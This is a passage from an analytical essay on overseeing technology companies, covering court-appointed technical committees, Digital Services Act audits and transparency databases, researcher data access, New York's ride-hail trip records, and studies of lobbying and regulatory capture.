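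Rules that keep the committee independent also make it harder to staff. Members and staff may not work for Google or a competitor for a year after they leave, unless the court approves. That August, in the Justice Department's *Joint Status Report* (2026), the government and Google proposed a list of the companies covered, including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity. An engineer who understands search and AI well enough to check Google's claims would give up many of the best jobs in the field for a year, which is a better argument for high pay than any comparison with expert witnesses.

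By autumn the remedies had still not reached competitors. In April the government had told Mehta that competitors might get data in late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest. In October Google complained that the government's proposed measures went beyond Mehta's order (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026) reported that Mehta voiced concern on 30 October about how long the preparations were taking.

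The committee has begun to give technical advice, however. In November it told Mehta that Google could supply search results to generative AI companies while blocking "grounding", the use of those results to support a chatbot's answers, according to *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026). Without such advice, a judge would have had to choose between the opposing sides' experts on this sort of technical question.

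The appeals court will hear the case in January 2027 (Perlman 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). The government must give 45 days' notice before any competitor receives data or syndicated results, so that Google can again ask for a pause. If it gave notice in early December, competitors would first get access in the second half of January. The judgment lasts six years from February 2026, and Mehta had allowed one of those years for setting up the committee.

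Good oversight cannot make up for a weak remedy. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, welcomes that the committee and the government lead on implementation, whereas Europe's Digital Markets Act lets Google make the first design choices. But he notes that Google may still pay to be the default search engine on iPhones, and that competitors may use syndicated results for at most 40 percent of queries in the first year and a smaller share after that. A Google competitor helped fund the research behind his article. American judges also do not always want outsiders inside the company. In September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema, who had ruled against Google over its advertising business, declined to break up that business and ordered the company to appoint an internal compliance monitor (The News International's *US Judge rejects Google Ad tech breakup, orders open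 auctions* (2026)).

### Auditors under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs content and transparency on online platforms, made outside auditing routine. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report. The auditor has a legal right to access the platform's data and premises and to get answers from its staff. It must not have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, and it cannot audit the platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result.

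The platform still chooses the auditor. Meta hired the accounting firm EY for its first audit, TikTok hired KPMG, X hired FTI Consulting, and the foundation behind Wikipedia hired a small specialist, Holistic AI. The first reports came out in late 2024. For each duty, the auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. A single negative opinion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that missed one deadline gets the same overall result as one that failed every duty.

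Researchers criticized the first reports. Auditors had interpreted the same duties differently, which made platforms hard to compare, and some gave no opinion on matters the Commission was already investigating. They also relied on the platforms' own benchmarks. The rules require a platform to give its auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and for vague duties, such as reducing "systemic risks" to public debate or children's wellbeing, there were no others. If a platform defines a "timely" response to complaints as one within ten days, an auditor can confirm that it meets this target, but the opinion is only as demanding as the target. PwC's assessments had the same weakness, although DSA auditors have more extensive rights of access.

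The Commission opened its first formal DSA investigation, into X, in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports appeared. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over misleading blue check marks, an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. Outsiders could see much of this without an audit. Audits should be more useful for what outsiders cannot see, such as how a recommendation algorithm treats a 13-year-old. To judge that, an auditor needs a standard that the platform did not write, and the DSA does not provide one.

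### Payment, access and dismissal

| Overseer | Who chose it | What it could examine | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's assessor, 2012 order | Facebook, with FTC approval | Controls that managers had listed | An effective programme, despite Cambridge Analytica |
| Facebook's assessor, 2019 settlement | Facebook; the FTC can remove it | Facts it gathers and tests itself | Several gaps and weaknesses |
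| French monitor of Google | Google, with the authority's approval | What Google supplied | Too little cooperation to do the job |
| Microsoft committee | Government, Microsoft and their two nominees | Source code, staff, unreleased products | Thousands of faults in the documentation |
| Google search committee | Government, states, Google and their nominees | Source code, staff, documents, premises | First technical advice; oversight barely begun |
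| DSA auditors | The platform | Data, premises, staff | Mixed opinions, hard to compare |

The company paid the overseer in every row, including those where the overseer found a great deal, so payment alone cannot explain why some overseers failed. Whether the company can end the relationship seems to matter more. PwC could expect about ten more assessments after its first, so if each had earned it $1 million (an invented figure), a harsh first report would have put about $10 million at risk. Members of the Microsoft committee did not face this risk, because the company could not replace them when it disliked a finding.

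The title of the job made little difference. Both of Facebook's arrangements used an "assessor", with opposite results, and the Microsoft committee never called itself an auditor but did more auditing than anyone else in the table. Six cases cannot show how much of the difference came from access and how much from independence, since the Microsoft committee had both and also reported to a judge who could hold the company in contempt. The DSA auditors come closest to having access without independence, because the law gives them wide access but their client can replace them. Their first reports suggest that access alone is not enough, though those reports covered only one year, under rules that were new to everyone.

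The overseers with the most access disclose the least to the public. DSA platforms must publish their audits, with confidential passages removed. Members of the Google search committee cannot make public statements about its activities, and their reports are confidential. This confidentiality lets Google's engineers speak to them more freely, but outsiders will have to judge the committee from court filings by its opponents and sponsors.

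## Did compulsory reporting and data access close the gap?

The overseers inside Google report in confidence, but legislators have also required companies to report on themselves, often in public. A social network that handles complaints about hate speech can publish a total, such as the number of posts it removed, or a record of each removal, which lets readers do their own counts. It can also give outside researchers access to its data, so that they can study questions the company did not choose. A total is the easiest to supply, and it depends most on what the company decided to count.

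### Germany's complaint totals

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) took full effect in January 2018. Large social networks had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint. Any that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish a report every six months. Legislators wanted to use these reports to judge whether the law worked.

Heldt (2019), in *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, compared the first reports. The last column below gives the results of tests that the youth-protection body jugendschutz.net ran before the law existed, taken from the German government's evaluation of the law, Bundesregierung (2020).

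| Network | Complaints, January to June 2018 | Where users found the complaint form | Illegal posts removed after an ordinary user's complaint, earlier tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 886 | On a separate page, linked beside the company's legal details | 39% |
| YouTube | 214,827 | In the usual menu for reporting a post | 90% |
| Twitter | 264,818 | In the usual menu for reporting a post | 1% |

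Facebook had the most users and by far the fewest complaints. The button beside a post offered only categories from Facebook's own rules, such as "hate speech" or "violence", and the NetzDG form was elsewhere. According to Facebook's *NetzDG Transparency Report* (2018), the form asked for full contact details, the section of the criminal code that the post had broken, an explanation of why, and an electronic signature. Heldt adds that it warned users that a false statement could be punishable by law.

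The total covered only complaints made through that form, and it counted forms rather than posts. The 886 complaints named 1,704 posts, of which Facebook removed 362. Moderators checked each post against Facebook's own rules first and turned to German law only if the post passed. Facebook disclosed all this, and every figure may have been accurate, but the total measured how many people had found the form.

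In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million, out of a possible €5 million, for an incomplete report. Officials had noticed that the report did not match another in which Facebook described how it enforced its own rules (Drabiniok, *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook*, 2019). Facebook replied that the law was unclear (DW, *Germany fines Facebook over hate speech complaints*, 2019). It had a point, because the law did not oblige networks to build the NetzDG form into their existing menus, but the law did require a complaint procedure that users could easily recognise. Facebook's link to the form, beside the company's legal details, hardly meets that description.

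Peukert (2022), in *Das Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz*, found that the case against Facebook was still open in October 2021. It was the only one of 1,462 proceedings begun by mid-2020 to result in a fine, and it concerned reporting, not a failure to remove posts. After the fine, the number of posts Facebook counted under the law rose from 1,050 in the first half of 2019 to 4,274 in the second, but it remained tiny compared with its rivals' totals.

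The government learned more about removals from jugendschutz.net's tests than from the compulsory reports. The testers complained to every network in the same way, so the results were comparable. They also had to pose as ordinary users, because the networks removed nearly all of the same posts when jugendschutz.net reported them again under its own name.

### The EU's record of every decision

The DSA, the EU law that requires the platform audits, also requires online platforms to send the European Commission a "statement of reasons" each time they remove, demote or label something. The Commission publishes the statements in a database. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls this revolutionary compared with earlier reports, which gave outsiders only aggregate figures for periods of six months or more.

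The database opened on 25 September 2023. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) analysed about 156 million statements that eight social networks submitted in the first two months. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) covered about 353 million from the first 100 days. Each statement gives, in a standard format, the type of content, the ground for the decision, the action taken and whether software made the decision.

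Those samples made new comparisons possible, though some are hard to interpret. TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X. TikTok might enforce its rules more strictly, host more content that breaks them, or log as separate decisions what X logs as one. The statements leave out the posts themselves because the database must not contain personal data, so researchers cannot use a sample to tell which of these explains the difference.

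Platforms also left fields blank. Only 3 of the 16 very large platforms in *The DSA Transparency Database* filled in the optional field for the content's language, so a regulator could not tell from most of the records whether a platform moderated Bulgarian posts as carefully as English ones. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) graded one statement from each of 25 platforms and found that only five platforms stated that the content was not also illegal. One statement per platform shows little about any single company. But the omission matters because platforms usually act under their own rules, as Facebook did in Germany, and a regulator cannot tell from a blank field how much of the content was illegal.

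Wrong entries in the form are harder to spot than blank ones. In the early months, X reported that people had made all its decisions. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) found that Facebook and Instagram recorded no fully automated decisions in the database, although their own transparency reports described extensive use of fully automated moderation. It found the most inconsistencies at X. Collecting hundreds of millions of records doesn't solve this problem, because a company that misclassifies its decisions does so in every record.

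The form caused some of the mismatches. It had no field for actions against a whole account, so platforms had to file them under "other" and explain them in free text. A company may also define "automated" differently in two documents without meaning to mislead. The Commission has since prescribed a common template for the platforms' periodic reports, which should remove some of the innocent mismatches and make the rest harder to excuse.

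### Data for outside researchers

In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook agreed to supply data to academics through a new body, Social Science One, led by Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford. The main dataset arrived in February 2020, almost two years later. It described how users viewed and shared some 38 million web links, with random noise added to protect the users' privacy.

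In September 2021 the *New York Times* reported that the American figures Facebook had given researchers left out about half of its US users. Facebook had told researchers that the figures covered everyone, but they covered only people whose activity had revealed a political leaning. Researchers had been working with the data for a year and a half. If the included users saw a false story ten times on average and the omitted users saw it twice, the data would show an average of ten instead of about six.

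Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino had found the mistake by comparing the dataset with a list of widely viewed posts that Facebook had published that August. Like the German officials, he caught it because the company had described the same activity twice, so a company that published less would have been less likely to be corrected.

CrowdTangle, a tool Facebook bought in 2016, let researchers and journalists see which public posts drew the most reactions, comments and shares, without a special delivery of data. Journalists used it to publish lists of the most popular links, which American conservatives often dominated. Facebook executives objected, with some justification, that reactions do not measure how many people saw a post. Facebook responded in August 2021 with a list of widely viewed posts. The *New York Times* then revealed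 that Facebook had withheld an earlier edition, in which the most viewed link was an article suggesting that a Covid vaccine had killed a doctor.

Meta (formerly Facebook) closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes some data that CrowdTangle lacked, such as view counts. But researchers must apply to use it, and Meta restricted it to academic and non-profit institutions, which excluded most newsrooms.

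Meta could close the tool because it had offered it voluntarily. Article 40 of the DSA requires platforms to give researchers access to data. Researchers can apply directly to the platform for data that anyone can see on the site, and the platform must supply it "without undue delay". Since October 2025, they have also been able to apply through a national regulator for data that only the platform can see. If the regulator in the platform's home country, usually Ireland, decides that the researchers qualify, it orders the platform to hand over the data. The platform can ask for changes, for example to protect trade secrets, and it and the regulator can go to mediation.

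The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, tested the simpler route to data access. It included €40 million for obstructing researchers. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the Commission's reasoning, which a committee of the US House of Representatives obtained and released. For five months after the duty began, X had no procedure for applications and approved none. In May 2024 its acceptance rate was 4.7 percent. Three employees handled the work part-time. X would press applicants for details on one point and then reject them on another, and it unlawfully turned away researchers outside the EU. X sold the same data to any customer for $5,000 a month.

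X then proposed remedies, and the Commission accepted a revised version on 15 July 2026. X is to let eligible researchers copy public data from its site automatically, supply data free of charge and process applications faster. Samuel (2026) notes in *X's Data Access Remedies* that the Commission disclosed little about how the new vetting will work, and that the legal challenge to the decision is still before the EU courts. None of the applicants to X in a tracker run by the DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory, a research project, had obtained direct access. Disappointed applicants are probably more likely to share their correspondence with the tracker, but X's own acceptance rate was also low.

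One group got its data sooner by going to court. On 17 February 2026, judges in Berlin ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, unlimited access to public posts until 30 June, in time for Hungary's elections. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, explain that the group had lost an earlier case about a German election because it waited too long to sue. German courts expect anyone seeking an urgent order to act within a month or two. But the Commission treats a platform's silence as undue delay only after more than two months, according to the German site Netzpolitik's *Digital Services Act*. A researcher who waits until the silence counts as undue delay may therefore be too late to get an urgent order.

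The route to non-public data has produced less. According to Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, written after the Irish regulator issued its guidance in February 2026, the regulator had not yet ordered any platform to release data and had reportedly rejected one application. The route had opened only a few months earlier, so it was too early to judge how well it will work. In August the Commission brought Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, which it classed as a search engine, under these rules (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

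### New York's trip records

The most successful data requirement among these cases came from New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission. The commission had long collected an electronic record of every yellow taxi trip, and in 2014 it extended this requirement to companies that dispatch other hired cars. In January 2015 it suspended five of Uber's six New York bases for refusing to hand over their records. Uber then complied, and the commission later released data on 14.3 million Uber pickups from the first half of that year.

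The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *§ 59B-19 Operations* requires most car services to report each month, in a format the agency prescribes, the date, time and place of every pickup and drop-off and the driver's licence number. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission (2018) adopted rules that also require the largest companies, now Uber and Lyft, to supply detailed revenue data to keep their licences.

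The agency used its information to set drivers' pay. In 2018 it hired two labour economists, James Parrott and Michael Reich, to study the industry and assess a draft minimum. They found that drivers' median earnings had fallen by almost $3 an hour, from over $25, as the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission (2023) later recounted. The rule that followed, which took effect in February 2019, sets a minimum for each trip:

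minimum pay = (miles × $0.631 + minutes × $0.287) ÷ utilisation rate.

The utilisation rate is the share of drivers' time on the app that they spend with a passenger. The pay formula divides by this rate so that drivers are also paid for waiting. At the initial rate of 58 percent, a 7.5-mile trip that took 30 minutes paid the driver at least $23.00. The agency has since raised the amounts, and the Center for New York City Affairs' *Revised Expense Model* puts the number of drivers covered at 100,000.

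The agency could not have enforced this rule with totals alone. A company that paid $30 for half of such trips and $16 for the other half would report an average of $23 while underpaying half of them. Because the agency has a record of each trip in one format, it can apply the formula to every trip. It also publishes a version of the records, so outsiders can do much the same. The UCLA Labor Center's *Analysis of High Volume For-Hire Vehicle Data for New York City* (2023) used them to study pay and fares on behalf of a drivers' union.

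Suspension made Uber comply, but it was too severe a penalty for a batch of careless records. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission (2021) proposed specific penalties for late, incomplete and inaccurate submissions, and the rule took effect in July 2021. The commission's licensing power also put its demands for data on firmer legal ground. The city did not license home-rental sites such as Airbnb, and when it tried to make them hand over data on their hosts every month, a federal judge blocked the law in January 2019 as a probable breach of the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches.

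Like New York's trip data, the DSA database has a fixed format and individual records, and the Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. Two differences probably explain why New York got more out of its data. First, the agency used the fields it collected in a formula to check whether each trip paid the driver enough, so blank or wrong entries interfered with its own work. Second, drivers know how far they drove and what they earned, so a company that files false records risks being caught. A trip is also much easier to define than a moderation decision, so New York's success may not transfer to platforms whose harms can't be measured in units like miles and minutes.

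The records also put people's privacy at risk. In 2014 the agency answered a freedom-of-information request by releasing records of about 173 million taxi trips from the year before, with scrambled codes replacing the taxi and driver's licence numbers. There were few enough possible taxi numbers that Vijay Pandurangan, a software engineer, could compute the code for every one and undo the scrambling in about two hours. Anthony Tockar, a data scientist, then matched trips to photographs of celebrities getting into taxis and worked out where they had gone and what they had paid. He also traced late-night trips from a strip club to individual homes.

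The agency now publishes the zone where a trip began and ended instead of its exact location. That protects passengers better but makes the public data less useful for detailed research. The agency still knows which driver made each trip, so it can follow drivers' movements in a way most workers would not accept from a government.

Even with accurate records, the companies adapted to the rule. A lower utilisation rate raises the minimum for every trip. At 53 percent, the same 30-minute trip would have earned $25.17. In 2024 Uber and Lyft began locking drivers out of their apps at quiet times. A locked-out driver parked round the corner is still waiting for work, but that time no longer appears in the records, so utilisation looks higher. Uber blamed the pay rule for the lockouts. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission (2025) responded by limiting lockouts and demanding more data on when drivers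 are available. In its comments on the proposal, Uber (2025) described those limits as a restriction on companies' "ability to manage access to their proprietary platforms".

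## How do companies shape what officials know and believe?

New York's taxi agency could check what a company paid its drivers against a record of every trip. Officials form most of their views of an industry from less exact sources, such as meetings with its lobbyists, advice from its engineers, colleagues who used to work in it, academic studies and the news. Scholars use the term "epistemic capture" for industry influence over the research and public debate that officials rely on. An official who already sees a problem as a company does may never think to ask for facts that would change that view.

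### Lobbying money

American companies must report every quarter what they spend lobbying the federal government. Issue One (2026), a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, added up the filings of 11 of the largest technology, social media and AI companies and their main trade associations. Together they spent $41.8 million between January and June 2026, 10 percent more than a year earlier. Meta spent another $5.9 million in the next quarter, the most of any big technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

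AI developers spend less on lobbying, but their budgets are growing quickly. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Between July and September, the chipmaker Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record for each, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Those figures add up to $5.79 million, but the watchdog group POGO gave a total of $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting, because Nvidia used the tax code's definition of lobbying and the others used the lobbying law's. The different definitions make the companies hard to compare, but they do not obviously explain why POGO's total is $1.7 million higher.

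Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstates his case when he argues that all the money is on the side of having no regulation. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million in fees for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026), and some of that came from industries that AI threatens. The Recording Industry Association of America paid more than $1 million, and Bloomberg Government found that an association of songwriters and music publishers paid more than Anthropic or Apple. AI companies also disagree with one another. Anthropic has called for tighter controls on exports of AI chips to China, which Nvidia, the main seller of those chips, has opposed.

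Companies declare their EU lobbying budgets in the Transparency Register, and two groups that campaign for stricter lobbying rules, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compile the totals. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) covers organisations that declare at least €1 million a year. The 23 technology companies and associations among them declared €73 million, 58 percent more than in 2020 and more than finance, energy or chemicals. The two groups' October 2025 count also included smaller technology organisations and reached €151 million (Agence Europe, *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*, 2025). It covered 733 organisations (TechCentral.ie, *American tech giants strengthen their influence in Brussels*, 2025), ten of which accounted for €49 million (Euronews, 2025).

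| Who counted | Whose spending | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue One | 11 large companies and their trade associations, US | January to June 2026 | $41.8 million |
| Infobae, from filings | Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI, US | July to September 2026 | $5.8 million |
| Bloomberg Government | Any client paying lobbyists for AI-related work, US | 2025 | Almost $130 million |
| LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory | 23 technology organisations, EU | Latest year declared by May 2026 | €73 million |
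| The same two groups | 733 digital-industry organisations, EU | Latest year declared by October 2025 | €151 million |

The European figures are rough because registration is voluntary, companies declare a range, and the campaigners use the bottom of each range. The campaigners suspect that many companies declare too little. But when they complained about doubtful entries in 2025, the register's staff made corrections worth €47.7 million, of which €45.3 million were reductions.

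These totals exclude election spending. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports that technology companies and their leaders had put more than $190 million into super PACs for the 2026 midterm elections. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that one super PAC, Leading the Future, began its campaign by trying to defeat Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety bill. An affiliated group announced $10 million of advertising for a single federal rule that would override state AI laws.

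Lobbying disclosures omit grants to universities and think tanks, as well as many of the people who try to influence officials. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI early in the year, more than one for every two members of Congress. But American law requires a company to register an employee as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of that person's time, so a chief executive who visits a senator twice a year would not appear. Spending also doesn't show whether lobbying succeeds, since a company may spend more because it is losing. Lobbying spending reached a record in the autumn as the AI industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

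### What seventeen interviews found

Lobbying is only one way companies reach officials. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with people who work on AI policy, including congressional staff, academics and think tank employees. None of them worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei showed each interviewee a list of channels of influence and asked which mattered most in the United States.

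| Channel | Interviews naming it as important | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would lose an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Deference to executives and engineers |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
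| Donations and gifts | 4 | Supporting candidates who oppose AI rules |
| Revolving door, personal networks, shared group identity, public relations, influence on private auditors and standards bodies | 3 to 6 each | Hiring former congressional staff as lobbyists |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delaying a standards body |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending an agency more comments than it can assess |
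| Private threats | 0 | |

These counts measure perceptions. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews and donations in four, but that doesn't mean agenda-setting is nearly four times as powerful. Interviewees had just read a list and were likely to choose from it. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before AI companies' lobbying budgets and super PACs reached their present size, so donations might rank higher now.

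Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured. They worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, which George Stigler had considered the normal case. One of the three thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered in a business where a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

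### Meetings, hiring and technical advice

Private meetings leave few records in the United States, where a company's lobbying filing lists the agencies it lobbied but not the people it met or the dates. The European Commission publishes more. In 2025, companies accounted for 40 percent of meetings with the commissioners' personal staff and business associations for another 29 percent, according to LobbyControl. Non-governmental organisations accounted for 16 percent, down from 22 percent under the previous Commission.

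That November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would loosen parts of the EU's AI Act and the GDPR. It had tested its ideas at five workshops, where 114 of the 138 participants were companies and nine were civil society organisations. LobbyControl found that the proposal closely resembled what the large technology companies had asked for, though Meta complained that it "falls significantly short". But Mario Draghi had already singled out both laws for simplification in his 2024 report on European competitiveness, so the resemblance does not prove that the companies caused the change.

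People who move between government and industry take their knowledge with them. Cédric O, formerly France's minister for digital affairs, joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the AI Act that would have helped it. In the other direction, a former Meta lobbyist became one of Ireland's three data protection commissioners, and Britain's government appointed a former head of Amazon's British business as interim chair of its competition authority. Some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought the revolving door was not yet a major problem in AI policy, while others expected it to become one once rules were in force, because companies would want to hire the people who had written them.

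Companies also help pay for technically trained staff in Congress. A former congressional staffer told Wei that more technical expertise makes an office less likely to propose the most extreme forms of regulation. Perhaps the experts saw that those proposals would not work, or perhaps they had learned in industry which proposals to call extreme. An office without technical staff cannot easily tell which explanation is right, and it has the same trouble judging outside advice. The staffer recalled a hearing at which former officials now working for a cryptocurrency exchange mixed useful facts about preventing crime with points that suited the company.

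Companies can influence where a debate starts by writing the first draft of a standard. Interviewees mentioned the safety policy that Anthropic published in 2023 and the commitments that AI companies made to the White House that year. Wei and colleagues stress that such promises can be beneficial. But if officials have nothing else to compare them with, the promises can also become the measure of what is reasonable, as platforms' own benchmarks did in the first audits under the Digital Services Act.

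### Research and news coverage

Companies also pay for research that officials read. In 2026 Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues reported that about half of the social media studies in leading journals had ties to industry, through past funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of those ties went undisclosed. A small group of researchers with lasting relationships to the companies accounted for much of the industry-linked research. AI researchers depend on companies even more, because the companies own the computing power as well as the data. Nur Ahmed and colleagues calculated in 2023 that industry built 96 percent of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11 percent in 2010.

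*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists other links, such as joint appointments that let academics draw company salaries while publishing under a university's name. It also names three academic conferences on the social effects of computing that take sponsorship from large technology companies. This sponsorship does not keep criticism out, since the paper itself, which is highly critical, appeared at one of the three, and the interview study by Wei and colleagues appeared at another.

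A company can change the balance of research without changing anyone's mind. One of Wei's interviewees said that companies can support people who already agree with them. For example, five researchers might think a product safe and five think it harmful, with each writing two papers a year. If a company's grants let the first five write four papers each, an official who reads everything will find 20 papers on one side and 10 on the other, although the researchers are still evenly divided. Every paper may be honest and competent. If the grants were disclosed, the official could see why one side had published twice as much, but the imbalance would remain.

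The sources of other material can also be hard to trace. According to Social Europe's *How Big Tech money skews the European playing-field*, technology companies fund think tanks, start-up associations and consultancies, often without disclosure. In 2024 Meta coordinated an open letter in which European businesses asked for looser AI rules. LobbyControl found that Meta employed, funded or had a close partnership with at least a third of the signatories.

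News coverage also relies heavily on the companies. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of the *New York Times*'s AI coverage in which 67 percent of quotations came from representatives of technology companies and 6 percent from civil society. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since a journalist writing about a new product has to ask the company that made it. Two people with experience in Congress also told Wei that some outlets could be "super anti-tech".

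### A hundred news articles

Birhane and colleagues also drew up a list of 27 mechanisms that can lead to capture, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what AI can do, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods around international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The team found 249 instances. Apart from attempts to influence research and public debate, the most common kind was disregarding or misinterpreting existing laws, such as those on competition, privacy and copyright.

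Two people coded each article separately. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and agreed on none for the remaining 35. Exact agreement is hard to reach with 27 labels to choose from. Coders who agreed on each of three labels 80 percent of the time would match completely on only about half of the articles. But the lack of any overlap in about a third of the articles suggests that the categories were hard to apply. The coders then discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on, so another pair might have arrived at a different total than 249 instances.

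The choice of articles mattered even more. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles that researchers had shared and in 3 percent of the Reuters reports. The shared articles were ones that people concerned about capture had noticed, and neither percentage measures how often companies lobby.

The labels also cover more than misconduct by companies. One applies when a government repeats an industry's arguments, so a minister who sincerely believed that the AI Act was too burdensome could add to the total, though that alone would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not measure how far capture occurs. They documented a wide range of reported conduct, so their data could not include a private meeting that no journalist heard about.

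### Evidence in public comments

Researchers can test Wendy Wagner's theory of information capture more directly. If companies gain control of rules by overwhelming agencies with technical material, their public comments should contain a lot of it.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected the comments in 40 AI-related dockets, the files in which American agencies invite and gather responses to a proposed rule or question. They removed copies from mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, which left 2,664 of the original 13,698. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

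Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. A business comment of typical length cited about four. In comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times and government bodies 2.2 times. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited 1.7 times as many. The gap was widest for research articles, where universities cited about eight times as many as businesses.

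Businesses also did not stand out for citing their own work. Of 779 commenters, 38 made about 55 percent of all self-citations, and these were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of the citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5 percent for universities.

These results count against that simple prediction, and they fit the earlier interviews, since information overload came up in only one of them. There are several reasons not to conclude more than this. One is that Wagner was concerned with the volume of material, which a comparison at equal length leaves out. In Tran and colleagues' model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4, so a business that wrote twice as much as a university would cite about as many sources.

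Citations are also a poor measure of how hard a comment is to check. A company describing tests on its own unreleased model has nothing public to cite, and nobody outside the company can verify its claims. Many of the 40 dockets have not led to binding rules, and a company has little reason to sue over a report or a request for information, so those dockets lack one source of the pressure Wagner described.

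Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers" because the groups drew on many kinds of source. That label seems generous, since a campaign group can cite 50 sources that all support one side, and the study did not examine how commenters used their sources.

The study covers only what organisations were willing to publish, and according to Wei and colleagues, many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A company that meets officials regularly may have reason to keep its public comments thin, since competitors and critics can read them. If so, the low citation counts would be a sign of access to officials through other channels, but the comments can't confirm or rule this out.

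None of the three studies measured whether a rule changed. Tran and colleagues point to research on federal rules in general that comes closer. Jason and Susan Yackee found that business comments disproportionately influenced final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that agencies had not changed the binding text in about two thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, perhaps to protect the rule in court. Testing the influence of private meetings in the same way would require dated records of who met whom and the drafts written before and after. The European Commission publishes some of this information, but American lobbying filings contain none of it.

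## Was it capture, or something else?

Lobbying totals, private meetings and research grants show that companies try to influence officials. They don't show that the officials gave way, or that the public lost by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that critics allege capture far too readily, and that anyone who does so ought to show three things:

- a model of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong
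- a shift of policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- action by the industry, with that intent, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

The public interest is hard to define. Some scholars infer it from the repeated decisions of voters and their representatives, and others add up gains and losses as welfare economists do. Carpenter and Moss don't choose between these measures, but they expect anyone who alleges capture to state one openly so that others can challenge it.

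Critics who allege capture often offer a motive instead of evidence of industry action and intent. Carpenter and Moss blame the example of George Stigler, who held that scholars should infer a law's real purpose from its effects. The economist Roger Noll objected that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

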